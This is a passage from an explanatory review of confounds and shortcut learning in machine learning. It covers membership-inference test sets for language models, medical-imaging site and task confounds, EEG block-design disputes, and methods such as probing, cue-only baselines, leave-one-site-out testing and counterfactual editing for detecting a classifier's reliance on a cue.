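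When the attack began after 74 minutes, the number of packets changed sharply and all normal activity seemed to stop, which would be unlikely on a real network. The comparison means that a good score on this recording is no evidence that a detector can find an infection hidden in ordinary traffic, but it does not establish that Kitsune relied on the packet count.

### Was a text in the training data?

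Companies often keep the training data of their language models secret. Membership inference means trying to find out whether a model was trained on a particular text, for instance to prove that copyrighted material was used or to check whether a test leaked into the training data. Most methods use the model's outputs, such as the probability it assigns to each word. To test a method, researchers need some texts that the model was trained on, called members, and some that it wasn't trained on.

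An easy way to collect texts that were in a model's training data (members) and texts that weren't (non-members) is to choose them by date. The WikiMIA test set takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that simple methods can tell such texts apart without consulting the model. The simplest rule extracts the dates mentioned in a text and labels the text a member if the latest date is before 2023. When 5% of non-members were wrongly labelled as members, the rule identified 52.3% of members, while the best published method, which consulted the model, identified 43.2%. A classifier that used only the words in the text identified 94.7%.

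Das and colleagues found rules of this kind, which they call blind, for eight published test sets, and each rule beat the best reported method. These are four of the eight:

| Test set | How the two groups differ | False positives allowed | Best published method | Blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Before 2017, after 2022 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Research papers, wide range | All earlier papers, March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
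| Research papers, narrow range | February 2023, March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | English captions, translated captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Even papers written one month apart differed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and papers from that month were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to mention it or to contain a file name used for a March conference deadline. But narrowing the dates had removed most of the confound, so the blind rule's advantage on this test set was tiny, and guessing would already catch 1%.

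When a blind rule beats the published methods, those methods may have relied on dates or translated wording, or they may have detected real membership less well than the rule detected dates. The test cannot distinguish the two. There is some direct evidence that the methods relied on dates. Das and colleagues recount that when Duan and colleagues compared older members with newer non-members, existing methods scored better as the gap in dates widened.

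The same question has since come up for models that take images and text. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) describes mismatches in both date and source, and proposes a test model built entirely from public data as a remedy. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked recent text and image test sets with simple classifiers that don't use the model, and found severe mismatches in most. LAION-MI was mostly unaffected, but Das and colleagues had already beaten the published methods on it by looking for rare words in the captions, so a test set can pass one check of this kind and fail another.

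*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using the order of the training texts. Developers shuffle the texts before training begins, so those used before a given step differ only by chance from those used after it. A copy of the model saved at that step was trained on the first group and not on the second. For the Pythia family of language models, blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on these groups, which is chance level. Six published methods did no better, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of five sizes.

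Membership can still be detected. Wang and colleagues point to a method that succeeds by training many comparison models, though it takes much more computation. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, also found some signal with methods that take less. They matched members and non-members of the OLMo 2 models' training data on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. A blind classifier based on word counts had an average AUC of 0.50, and the best method that consulted the model had 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some methods shifted by as much as 0.42, far more than the best method's advantage over chance.

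The 0.68 may partly reflect a small confound. Shi and colleagues discarded any non-member if at least a fifth of its short word sequences also occurred in the training data. They could not do the same for members, whose sequences all occur there. Wang and colleagues warn that filtering only one group can make the groups differ, and report that a word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on parts of an earlier test set filtered in this way. Shi and colleagues' word-count check found no such difference, but it ignores word order. Members could still contain more stock phrases, which a language model could easily predict whether or not it had been trained on that text.

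### Cues that come with the task

A cue can accompany the label for reasons other than mixed sources, as it does in Waterbirds and CelebA, two standard benchmarks for shortcut learning. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, like those that Hermann and colleagues altered, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender as the cue.

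In both benchmarks, two labels and two values of the cue make four groups, such as waterbirds on land. Average accuracy can hide failures in the rare groups, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. They can compute it only because someone recorded the cue for every image.

Computer code provides unplanned examples. Arp and colleagues studied classifiers that identify a programmer from coding style, using 1,632 files by 204 contestants in a Google programming competition. All the contestants solved the same eight problems, so the subject of a program could not reveal its author. But contestants work against the clock, and most paste their own template into every file, including parts that the program never uses. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods dropped by 48%.

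They then deleted the unused code from the training files as well and retrained the classifiers. This time accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level, so the classifiers had relied on the templates more than they needed to. Coding style contained nearly enough information on its own, but the classifiers had used the easier cue. With the cough recordings, by contrast, matching people on symptoms during training uncovered hardly any further signal.

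In another case, the input lacked part of the intended signal. VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for security flaws in code. Many of these flaws occur when a program writes more data into a block of memory, called a buffer, than the buffer can hold. In VulDeePecker's dataset of 39,757 pieces of code, 74% had no flaw, but the share was 115 of 116 for pieces with a buffer of size 32 and 96 of 100 for those with size 1,024. Size alone does not make a buffer safe, so this pattern comes from how people wrote or collected the examples.

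VulDeePecker could not have read these sizes directly, because its preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders. It also cuts every piece of code to 50 symbols. After these steps, it can be impossible to tell whether the data would fit into the buffer. VulDeePecker still had an AUC of 0.984. Arp and colleagues trained a much simpler classifier that only registers which short sequences of symbols occur, and it reached 0.986. At the same rate of false alarms, the simpler classifier caught 96.3% of the flaws, while VulDeePecker caught 81.8%. VulDeePecker's high score therefore required no understanding of how the program runs, and probably came from differences in wording between the flawed and the sound examples.

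### A new confound with every task

Developers often keep training a model as new data arrive, and each new batch may have a confound of its own. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biologist whose classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. The biologist asks colleagues for pictures of huskies without snow, but one colleague's pictures all have a watermark, so the classifier can now use the watermark.

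To study this, the researchers generated simple scenes of four objects each. A scene is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube. Training has three stages, called tasks. In the first, every positive scene also contains a blue object and no negative scene does. In the second, the extra cue is a metal object, and in the third, a large one. The final test uses scenes where none of these cues is linked to the label, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

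The researchers made two versions of the data. In one, each cue appears only in its own task. In the other, a cue can appear under either label in the other tasks, so that some negative scenes in the second task contain a blue object. These are the final test results for ResNet-18, which reached 97.0% when trained on scenes without confounds:

| Training | Each cue only in its own task | Cues under both labels elsewhere |
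|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| One after another, keeping all earlier images | 49.9% | 72.6% |
| All three tasks together | 50.0% | 95.7% |

In the first version, even training on all the data at once failed, because the rule "blue, metal or large" fits every training scene and the network could use it without learning to detect the sphere and the cube. Adding data with a different confound does not help if the old cue never appears with the other label. Likewise, adding a second hospital with its own telltale marker does not train a network to ignore the marker from the first.

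In the second version, no simple combination of cues fits all the scenes, and joint training nearly solved the problem. The network did much worse when it received the tasks in turn, even though by the end it was training on the same images as in joint training. It had learned to use blue objects first and never fully unlearned this. Common methods for preventing a network from forgetting earlier tasks stayed between 49% and 51% with room to store 100 images. These methods are designed to preserve what the network has learned, which here included the shortcut.

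The effect of task order may depend on the model. Busch and colleagues also tested a system that lists the objects in a scene and their properties, then classifies the list. It reached 70.8% with joint training and 69.9% with the tasks given in turn and all earlier images kept, so the order made almost no difference.

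## How do site-level and task-level confounds differ?

A scanner's signature and a chest drain are both visible features that can be associated with the label in a dataset, but the associations arise in different ways. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend using a causal diagram to show how such associations arise. In the diagram, an arrow from A to B means that forcing A to change would make B more or less likely.

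### The causal diagrams

In each case below, an arrow also runs from the disease to the image, and this is the intended signal. The confound adds a second route:

- Site-level: scanner signature ← hospital → share of sick patients
- Task-level, through treatment: disease → treatment → drain in the image
- Task-level, through a trait: signs of age in the image ← age → disease

In both the hospital and age diagrams, one cause affects both the cue and the label. The hospital varies only between sources, so the scanner predicts the disease only when someone pools patients from several sources, which can be as small as the two departments at Mount Sinai. Age varies between patients within every source, so a cue that depends on age can predict the label even in data from a single source.

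Castro and colleagues put the same idea into probabilities. Let *d* be the source of the data, *y* the label, *b* the state of the patient's body and *x* the image. When the disease determines the label, as with a biopsy result, the data from each source follow from three factors:

P(*y* | *d*) × P(*b* | *y*, *d*) × P(*x* | *b*, *d*)

The three factors are the prevalence of the disease, how the disease appears in the body, and how the machine records the body. A scanner becomes a confound when prevalence and the way the machine records the body both vary with the source. A drain is part of how the disease appears in the body, if the body includes what doctors have put into it, and it predicts the label even when all the data come from one source.

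Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on high-resolution prostate scans of mostly younger men but intended for use on ordinary scanners and older men. They warn that the model may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. This could happen only if the training data contained both high-resolution and ordinary scans, because image quality can't help predict risk if it never varies.

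The way cases are selected can also create an association. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict a film's score in the dataset even if it does not among all films. This selection produces a site-level confound when sources select cases differently. It produces a task-level confound when they all select cases in the same way, as when people take a COVID-19 test because they feel ill.

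Veitch and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually invariant if changing the cue, with all else the same, never changes the output. Nobody can observe the same patient as a different hospital would have recorded them, so the researchers derived conditions that ordinary data can at least contradict. The right condition depends on the direction of the arrow between input and label:

- If the label causes the input, scores should be independent of the cue among cases with the same label.
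- If the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the cue, scores should be independent of the cue overall.

A perfect pneumonia classifier would flag 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. It would meet the first condition but fail the second. Enforcing the second condition, so that it flagged equal shares at both hospitals, would make it miss sick patients or flag healthy ones. Veitch and colleagues saw a similar problem when they predicted product categories from the text of reviews, where the category influences the text. Enforcing the second condition made their model more sensitive to swapped adjectives, which should not have affected its predictions.

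To find the direction of causation between image and label, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing could have changed an outline that someone drew on the image, but not a biopsy result. Labels from radiologists' reports fall in between, because radiologists look at the image and may also know the patient's other test results.

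The conditions have limits. In the diagrams of Veitch and colleagues, a common cause or a selection rule links the cue and the label, so the diagrams do not cover a drain, which results from the disease. Researchers also cannot check the conditions for hospitals outside their data, and a new hospital may have a scanner that no hospital in the data uses.

### What follows in practice

Most of the practical differences follow from whether the association exists between sources or within them:

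| | Site-level confound | Task-level confound |
|---|---|---|
| Where the association holds | Across the pooled sources | Within each source, and wherever patients and practices are similar |
| Effect on ranking within one hospital | Little, if all patients share a scanner | Changes which patients rank highest |
| Does an external test expose it? | Usually | Often not |
| Do metadata record it? | Often, as hospital, scanner or date | Age and order priority often, drains and ink seldom |
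| Typical harm | Wrong risks at a new hospital or after a change of scanner | Missed patients who lack the cue, and little new information for the doctor |
| Remedy that fits | Both labels from every source, in similar proportions | Comparison of patients who are alike on the cue, more cases without it, better labels |

The entries on external tests have exceptions. An external test can miss a site-level cue, such as the patients' position in the COVID-19 X-rays, and a test at a clinic that never marks moles with ink would expose a classifier's reliance on ink, a task-level cue.

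Many developers do not run an independent external test. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm such a test in only 173 (24.5%).

Metadata help reveal a confound only if someone thinks to use them. The archive at Mount Sinai listed the department for most portable X-rays, but Zech and colleagues found the difference in machines only by looking at the images.

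A remedy for one kind of confound may not fix the other. If prevalence is equalised across hospitals, a classifier can still use drains as a shortcut. Matching patients on drains likewise doesn't stop it from using differences between scanners. Castro and colleagues caution that making images from different sources alike can do harm when prevalence differs. A hospital with more disease should have more images that show disease, and forcing its collection to match another hospital's may erase part of that difference.

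### When is it legitimate to use the cue?

Doctors also consider where a patient comes from, and Bayes' rule explains why. The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of not having it. A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Multiplying the odds before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it. For a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5, the results at the two hospitals are:

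| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 34.2% | 1.2% |
| Odds before the finding | 0.520 | 0.0121 |
| Odds after the finding | 2.60 | 0.0607 |
| Probability after the finding | 72% | 6% |

A classifier that ignored the hospital and gave both patients the same probability would be wrong about at least one of them. Zech and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they set the threshold at each hospital to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. Of the X-rays that the jointly trained network flagged, 49.1% were positive at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.5% at the NIH.

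Using the hospital to make predictions is therefore legitimate if the output is meant to be the patient's overall risk and the prevalence is up to date. Suppose a central service reads X-rays from both hospitals and wants to start with those most likely to show pneumonia. The network's pooled AUC of 0.931 would be useful to this service. But the service already knows which hospital sent each image, so the network doesn't have to infer it from a metal marker. Staff could enter each hospital's prevalence separately and update it when it changes, which is the idea behind recalibration.

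The cue fails when it no longer predicts prevalence. If an outpatient clinic with a prevalence of 1.2% bought Mount Sinai's old scanners, a network that had learned to associate them with a prevalence of 34.2% could estimate a patient's risk at 72% when the correct figure is 6%. Zech and colleagues compared predicted with observed risks using a calibration slope, which is 1 when the two rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 when they applied the Mount Sinai network to NIH images, and 10.4 when they applied the NIH network to Mount Sinai images.

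A doctor who uses a network's output can count the hospital twice, just as they can with a patient's age. The prevalence across both hospitals' images was 10.3%, or odds of 0.114. For a Mount Sinai patient with the finding, an accurate network would output a probability of 72%, or odds of 2.60. That is about 23 times the pooled odds, with a factor of 5 from the finding and about 4.5 from the hospital. A doctor who starts from Mount Sinai's own prevalence and treats the whole factor of 23 as new evidence will arrive at 92% instead of 72%, because that prevalence already includes the hospital's factor of 4.5.

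It is less clear how much this double counting matters in practice. In the hip fracture simulation by Badgeley and colleagues, adding the image score to the patient data still raised the AUC above the 0.79 achieved with patient data alone, even though the two overlap. However, AUC measures only how well patients are ranked, and double counting can make the predicted probabilities far too extreme without changing the ranking much.

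*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. They attributed this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and neglecting the overlap between the AI's information and their own. These two errors can have opposite effects, so neglecting the overlap does not always make a doctor overconfident.

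The absence of a task-level cue can be as misleading as its presence. Suppose 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, as do 5% of other patients. The absence of a drain then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which is enough to cancel a finding with a ratio of 5. This inference is correct for an average hospital patient. But in an emergency department, where doctors have not yet treated anyone, the absence of a drain carries no information, and a classifier that used it would underestimate everyone's risk.

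### Should a model use patient traits?

The case for letting a model use a trait is strongest when the trait is a real risk factor. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of age and Alzheimer's disease. Older people will be at higher risk at any hospital that uses the model, so training it to ignore signs of age in brain scans would make its predictions worse. If the model can't judge age well from the scan, developers may need to supply the age separately. Doing so also makes it clear to the doctor that the score already takes age into account.

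A trait can also change what a disease looks like. Jones and colleagues note that breast cancer appears differently in men and women because their breast density differs. A model may therefore need information about sex to interpret the image. The disease may also be harder to detect in one group, so unequal accuracy would not prove that the model is biased.

Their main example against using a trait concerns skin lesions. Racial groups may have unequal access to dermatology clinics, so the share of malignant lesions among clinic patients can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to biology. A model trained on those patients would learn the difference as if it were a risk factor, and would overestimate or underestimate one group's risk in a setting with equal access.

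The age example and the skin example look the same in the data, because in both, one group has more disease. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the association would still exist in a setting without bias. The association between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, but the one that comes from access to clinics would not.

If access to a clinic stays unequal, a model that uses race may give accurate risks for the patients who come, and removing race would make those risks less accurate. The same model would give inaccurate risks in a screening programme that invited everyone, so developers have to decide which setting the model is for. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) concludes that every method of correcting bias rests on causal assumptions, including ethical ones about which associations to keep.

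Biased labels are a stronger reason not to use traits. If doctors underdiagnosed a group in the training data, a model that detects group membership can repeat their mistakes, and an internal test will count those mistakes as correct. Relying on the association could do harm even if it held at every hospital.

Sometimes the trait is only a proxy for another variable. Juodelyte and colleagues point out that in images of skin, ethnicity may stand for skin colour. Skin colour affects how a lesion looks, so developers can address it directly, for example by including more images of darker skin, without settling whether the model should be allowed to use ethnicity.

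### Batches that coincide with the task

Some confounds don't fit neatly into either column of the table, because a batch within a single laboratory coincides with the task. The best-known dispute concerns electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell from a person's EEG which of 40 kinds of object the person was looking at. Its accuracy was 82.9%, against 2.5% for guessing.

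Six people each viewed 2,000 pictures, for half a second per picture. All 50 pictures of each kind of object appeared in a single block, and the training and test sets both contained pictures from every block. EEG signals drift slowly, partly because of electrical changes in the skin, so the network could have recognised the block instead of the object.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reanalysed the data and made new recordings of one person, with the pictures either in blocks or in random order:

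| Recordings and labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original recordings, original code | 93.7% |
| Original recordings, slow signals filtered out | 30–32% |
| Original recordings, tested on a person left out of training | About 3% |
| New recordings in blocks, best classifier | 100% |
| New recordings in random order | 1–3% |
| Random order, with one arbitrary label per block | Near 100% |

The result with arbitrary labels is the strongest evidence, because the pictures in each of those blocks shared only the time when the person saw them. The failure on a new person is weaker evidence, since brain signals also differ between people for other reasons. Li and colleagues also reached 92.9% accuracy with a single millisecond of the original recordings, although a brain's response to a picture unfolds over time.

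The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that slow drift had inflated their result, and reported about 50% accuracy after filtering, but denied that drift explained the rest. They argued that a classifier relying on drift would have matched the ten-second blank-screen periods between blocks to a neighbouring block, whereas theirs did so only slightly more often than chance. They attributed the strong drift in the critics' recordings to sessions of over 23 minutes without reported breaks, compared with about four minutes in their own.

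Their tests suggest that drift was weaker in the original recordings than in the critics', but don't establish that the remaining 50% came from the objects, because each kind of object still appeared in only one block per person. When Palazzo and colleagues showed pictures in random order and used the correct labels, their accuracy was also at chance. They argue that this could be because blocks produce a clearer brain response, and they acknowledge that both teams' experiments were small.

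A block is like a very small site in origin, since it reveals when a sample was recorded, but it can also persist across recordings, as a task-level cue does. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), a follow-up by the critics, argues that an EEG signal reveals how much time has passed since the recording began. If a second session shows the objects in the same order, the elapsed time still predicts the object, and a test on that session can miss the confound. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a possible case. A classifier mostly confused letters that are neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, which would make sense if participants had written the letters in alphabetical order.

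Some confounds remain even when stimuli are shown in random order. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined studies that trained and tested classifiers on responses to the same pictures, so a classifier could recognise a particular picture without recognising its category. They identified 16 affected publications and estimated that these overstated their models' accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%.

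The Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus, or ZuCo, allows a comparison of two recording schedules. Participants read sentences either normally or while searching for a particular fact, such as a person's employer. In the first version, they did the two tasks on different days. In the second, other participants alternated between the tasks in 14 blocks within one session. Hollenstein, Tröndle and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data*, trained classifiers to tell the tasks apart. These are their median accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

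| Input to the classifier | Separate days | Alternating blocks |
|---|---|---|
| EEG from all electrodes, same person | 100% | 90% |
| EEG from all electrodes, new person | 48% | 52% |
| Eye movements, same person | 82% | 70% |
| Eye movements, new person | 60% | 60% |
| Text of the sentence only | 58% | 65% |

When the classes were recorded on separate days, a classifier using EEG from the first tenth of a reader's fixations (the moments when the eye rests on a word) was over 99% accurate for most readers. This suggests that the classifier identified the recording day.

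As a control, Hollenstein and colleagues used a third reading task that participants had done half on one day and half on the other. A classifier could identify the day from the full EEG data just as well when the task was the same. The researchers conclude that the day cannot entirely explain the high accuracy. But their result seems to show that the day alone would be enough to produce that accuracy, although it does not prove that the classifier used nothing else.

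Alternating the tasks removed the difference between days but not between blocks. Sentences from the same block were in both the training and the test data, and a classifier could identify the block from the EEG with high accuracy, so the 90% may partly come from recognizing blocks. Eye movements distinguish the tasks more clearly, because people skipped 45% of the words when searching and 33% when reading normally. But on new people in the second version, the eye-movement classifier was less accurate than the one that used only the text, so the choice of sentences for the two tasks was also a confound.

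## How can you tell whether a classifier relies on a confound?

Hollenstein and colleagues could identify the recording day from their EEG data, but this did not show whether their classifier had used the day to tell the reading tasks apart. Many tests for confounds also fail to show whether a classifier uses a cue. Some show only that the cue is present, and others only that it would be enough to explain the score. The most direct evidence comes from changing the cue and checking whether the output changes. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), a toolkit that combines several of these methods, points out that they developed largely in parallel, in research on fairness, causal inference and what networks encode.

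### Reading the cue from the features

The last layer of a typical network multiplies a set of numbers, called features, by weights and adds up the results. Researchers can probe the features for a cue by freezing the earlier layers and training only a new last layer to predict the cue. Ramos and colleagues did this with image encoders. *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification* (Souza, Winder and colleagues, 2024) probed a network that detects Parkinson's disease from brain scans. The study had 1,880 scans from 41 centres, and the network had been given no information about the centre, the scanner or the patient's sex.

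| Predicted from the features | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease (original last layer) | 2 | 74% |
| Sex | 2 | 75% |
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% |
| Centre | 41 | 71% |

The figure for sex is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing "male" would be correct for 65% of the test scans. The figures for scanner and centre are striking, because the features predicted which of 19 scanner models produced a scan more accurately than they predicted the disease.

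Still, a cue that can be read from the features need not influence the output. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, illustrate this with a classifier of coloured shapes that uses the same two features for colour and shape but weights them differently. Similarly, suppose a classifier's disease score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the scanner can be identified from *x*₁ − *x*₂. If *x*₁ rises by 1 and *x*₂ falls by 1, the difference changes by 2 but the disease score stays the same. A new last layer trained to identify the scanner would do so easily, although the original layer doesn't use that difference.

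Experiments confirm that how easily a confound can be read from a network's features doesn't always match how much the network relies on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes networks trained to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In one training set the patient's sex matched the label in 99.5% of cases, and in another it was unrelated to the label. For one type of network, a new last layer could predict sex with an AUC of 0.924 after the skewed training and 0.909 after the balanced training, even though the balanced network did far better on its worst group. For a second type, the AUCs were 0.877 after the skewed training and 0.758 after the balanced training, so readability sometimes follows reliance, but not dependably.

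*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar gap in pretrained encoders. Sex was the easiest patient trait to decode, with an AUC of 0.942, but it contributed less than 0.001 on average to the prediction of X-ray findings. Heart failure was harder to decode, with an AUC of 0.774, but contributed more.

Souza and colleagues therefore added a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between true and predicted disease runs through a third variable, here the centre or scanner inferred from the features. For the centre, the indirect effect was 1.499 and the direct effect 1.490. These were effectively equal, since the standard errors were more than 0.2, although Souza and colleagues stress that the indirect effect was larger. For the scanner, the indirect effect was 0.728 and the direct effect 2.003.

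These results suggest that the network used the site, but differences in who each study recruited could also explain them. One contributing study supplied only healthy people, and another mainly recruited newly diagnosed patients. If early disease is harder to see, a classifier that used only signs of disease would also give different results at different sites, and the difference would appear in the analysis as an effect of the site.

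One test is to train a linear probe to predict the confound from the features that feed the classifier's last layer. The result is more informative when the probe fails, because a last layer that only computes weighted sums of those features can hardly rely on a confound that no weighted sum reveals. This applies to both site-level and task-level confounds, as long as someone recorded them.

### Classifiers trained to detect one cue

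A developer can also look for a cue in the data before training any disease classifier. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained networks they call shortcut detectives to detect differences in the contrast or sharpness of chest X-rays. For contrast, they split 46,894 normal X-rays at random into two halves, altered the contrast of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since neither half showed any disease, the network could separate them only by contrast. They trained the sharpness detective in the same way.

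The researchers then tested each cue detector in two ways. The first test used COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, which had collected positive and negative cases in the same hospitals during the same months. If contrast and sharpness do not differ between such classes, a detector should be unable to separate them, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This test checks that a detector isn't reacting to changes in contrast that the disease itself causes. In the second test, the researchers added the cue to one class. The AUC was 1.00 when the positive images had the cue and 0.00 when the negative images had it, which is also perfect separation, but with the classes swapped.

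In COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness detective separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective with 0.81. In three collections curated by medical professionals, the detectives' AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues count these three as free of both cues, although some of the values differ from 0.5 by more than sampling error. One of the three came from the Valencia region, where DeGrave and colleagues had found shortcuts in a different dataset. That earlier dataset combined images from different hospitals and periods, while the one Zhang and colleagues tested covered a single group of 11 hospitals over about three months.

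A detective, meaning a model trained to detect a particular cue, can show whether that cue is present in the data but not whether the classifier relies on it. Detectives are best suited to site-level cues, because contrast and sharpness depend on the machine and its settings. In principle, a developer could also train one to detect drains or ink by adding them to half of a set of normal images.

### How far the cue alone would get

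Once the cue has been recorded, the easiest check is to predict the label from the cue alone. A rule that used only whether people had symptoms matched the audio classifier for COVID-19, and rules that used only dates or words beat the published methods of membership inference.

Sometimes the labels alone are enough to calculate how well a classifier could do by using only the confound. Kanai (2026), in *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment*, trained models to match eight seconds of EEG from one pair of electrodes to a written description of what the person was doing. The final test had ten tasks from seven datasets. Five datasets contributed one task each, one contributed two and one contributed three. A classifier that recognised only the dataset, and always chose the same task for it, would classify every recording correctly in seven tasks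 and none in the other three. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the ten tasks, would be 70%. Whenever each class comes from a single source, the highest balanced accuracy a classifier can reach by recognising only the source is the number of sources divided by the number of classes.

The best of Kanai's models scored 30.13%, compared with 10% for guessing. The 70% is the imaginary classifier's score, not that of any trained model, and it shows that a score well above 30.13% could still come from the source alone. Kanai's models also had no labelled examples from the tested conditions, so unlike the imaginary classifier, they could not directly learn which dataset went with which task.

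Kanai removed the source as a cue by having the best model choose only between tasks from the same dataset. Its balanced accuracy was 50.34% for thinking versus breath-counting meditation (chance is 50%) and 34.43% for three driving conditions (chance is 33.33%). Either the model had relied on differences between datasets in the larger test, or these tasks look too similar in a single channel to tell apart. A separate classifier used 22 simple measurements of the signal to identify which of nine datasets a recording came from, with a balanced accuracy of 78.83%. This makes the first explanation possible, but Kanai acknowledges that it does not show that the task model used the same information.

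A baseline that uses only the suspected cue can expose a confound at the level of the site or the task. If the baseline scores as well as the classifier, the classifier's score is not evidence that it learned anything beyond the cue. The classifier may still have reached that score in another way. A classifier that beats the baseline may be combining the cue with the intended signal.

### Leaving a site out

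In leave-one-site-out testing, developers train the classifier on all sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat this for each site. If the classifier depends on recognising the sites it was trained on, it should do worse in this test than under a random split.

Developers should calculate the AUC separately for each left-out site and then average the results. If they pool the predictions first, the AUC again includes pairs of people from different sites. A left-out centre may use the same scanner model as a training centre, so a classifier that associates that scanner with disease could still rank such pairs correctly. This overlap is unavoidable in the Parkinson's collection, where 41 centres used only 19 scanner models. The AUC also cannot be calculated for the collection's source of exclusively healthy people, because it requires both classes.

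An external test can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Zhang and colleagues trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx, where both cues had been found, and another on the Henry Ford data. The COVIDx classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out images from its own collection, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections. The Henry Ford classifier had an AUC of 0.78 on its own held-out images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

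The close match between the Henry Ford results is good evidence against reliance on the site. It is much weaker evidence against reliance on task-level cues, such as chest drains, which other hospitals may share. The fall in performance for COVIDx could also have several causes at once, since the researchers tested for only two cues and the collections may differ in disease severity.

### Breaking and reversing the link

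A balanced test set removes the association between cue and label, and an inverted one reverses it. In an invented example of how much the choice of test set can matter, the intended signal gives the right label in 80% of cases, and the cue matches the label in 95% of the training data.

| What the classifier follows | Same link as in training (95%) | Balanced (50%) | Inverted (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
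| Cue only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Cue in 60% of cases, intended signal in the rest | 89% | 62% | 35% |
| Intended signal only | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The ordinary test ranks the three classifiers in exactly the wrong order. The inverted test separates them most clearly, but it is a worst case. A classifier that correctly weights a real risk factor such as age will also lose accuracy on this test, so a low score alone does not mean that the classifier should have ignored the cue.

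Balanced tests suit task-level confounds well because they don't require data from a second hospital. Badgeley and colleagues used one to show that their hip fracture classifier did no better than chance once patients were matched. But matching discards cases and works only for cues that were recorded.

Balancing the test set can also show that an apparent bias came from the set's makeup. Earlier studies had found different error rates between racial groups in chest X-ray classifiers, using test data with the same imbalances as the training data. In CheXpert, one of the two collections Glocker and colleagues examined, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than Asian and White patients, and 33% of their scans showed pleural effusion, compared with 41% to 42% for the other groups. Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets from the same scans, balanced for race, age and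 disease frequency. The differences in error rates shrank but did not disappear.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) argues that comparing a classifier's results on images with and without a cue cannot confirm shortcut learning, because the two groups of images may differ in other ways, as with drained and undrained lungs. The remedy is to compare each image with a copy in which the cue has been added or removed.

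### Editing the cue

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by swapping the left/right markers. Winkler and colleagues changed the skin itself, photographing moles before and after inking them. Such edits work well for a cue with clear edges. A patient's position or a scanner's signature affects the whole image, so researchers now use generative models to redraw the whole image.

Some methods turn an image showing disease into a healthy one and then examine what changed, which may include the disease, the markers and much else. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals* instead removes or adds only the suspected cue and measures how much the prediction changes.

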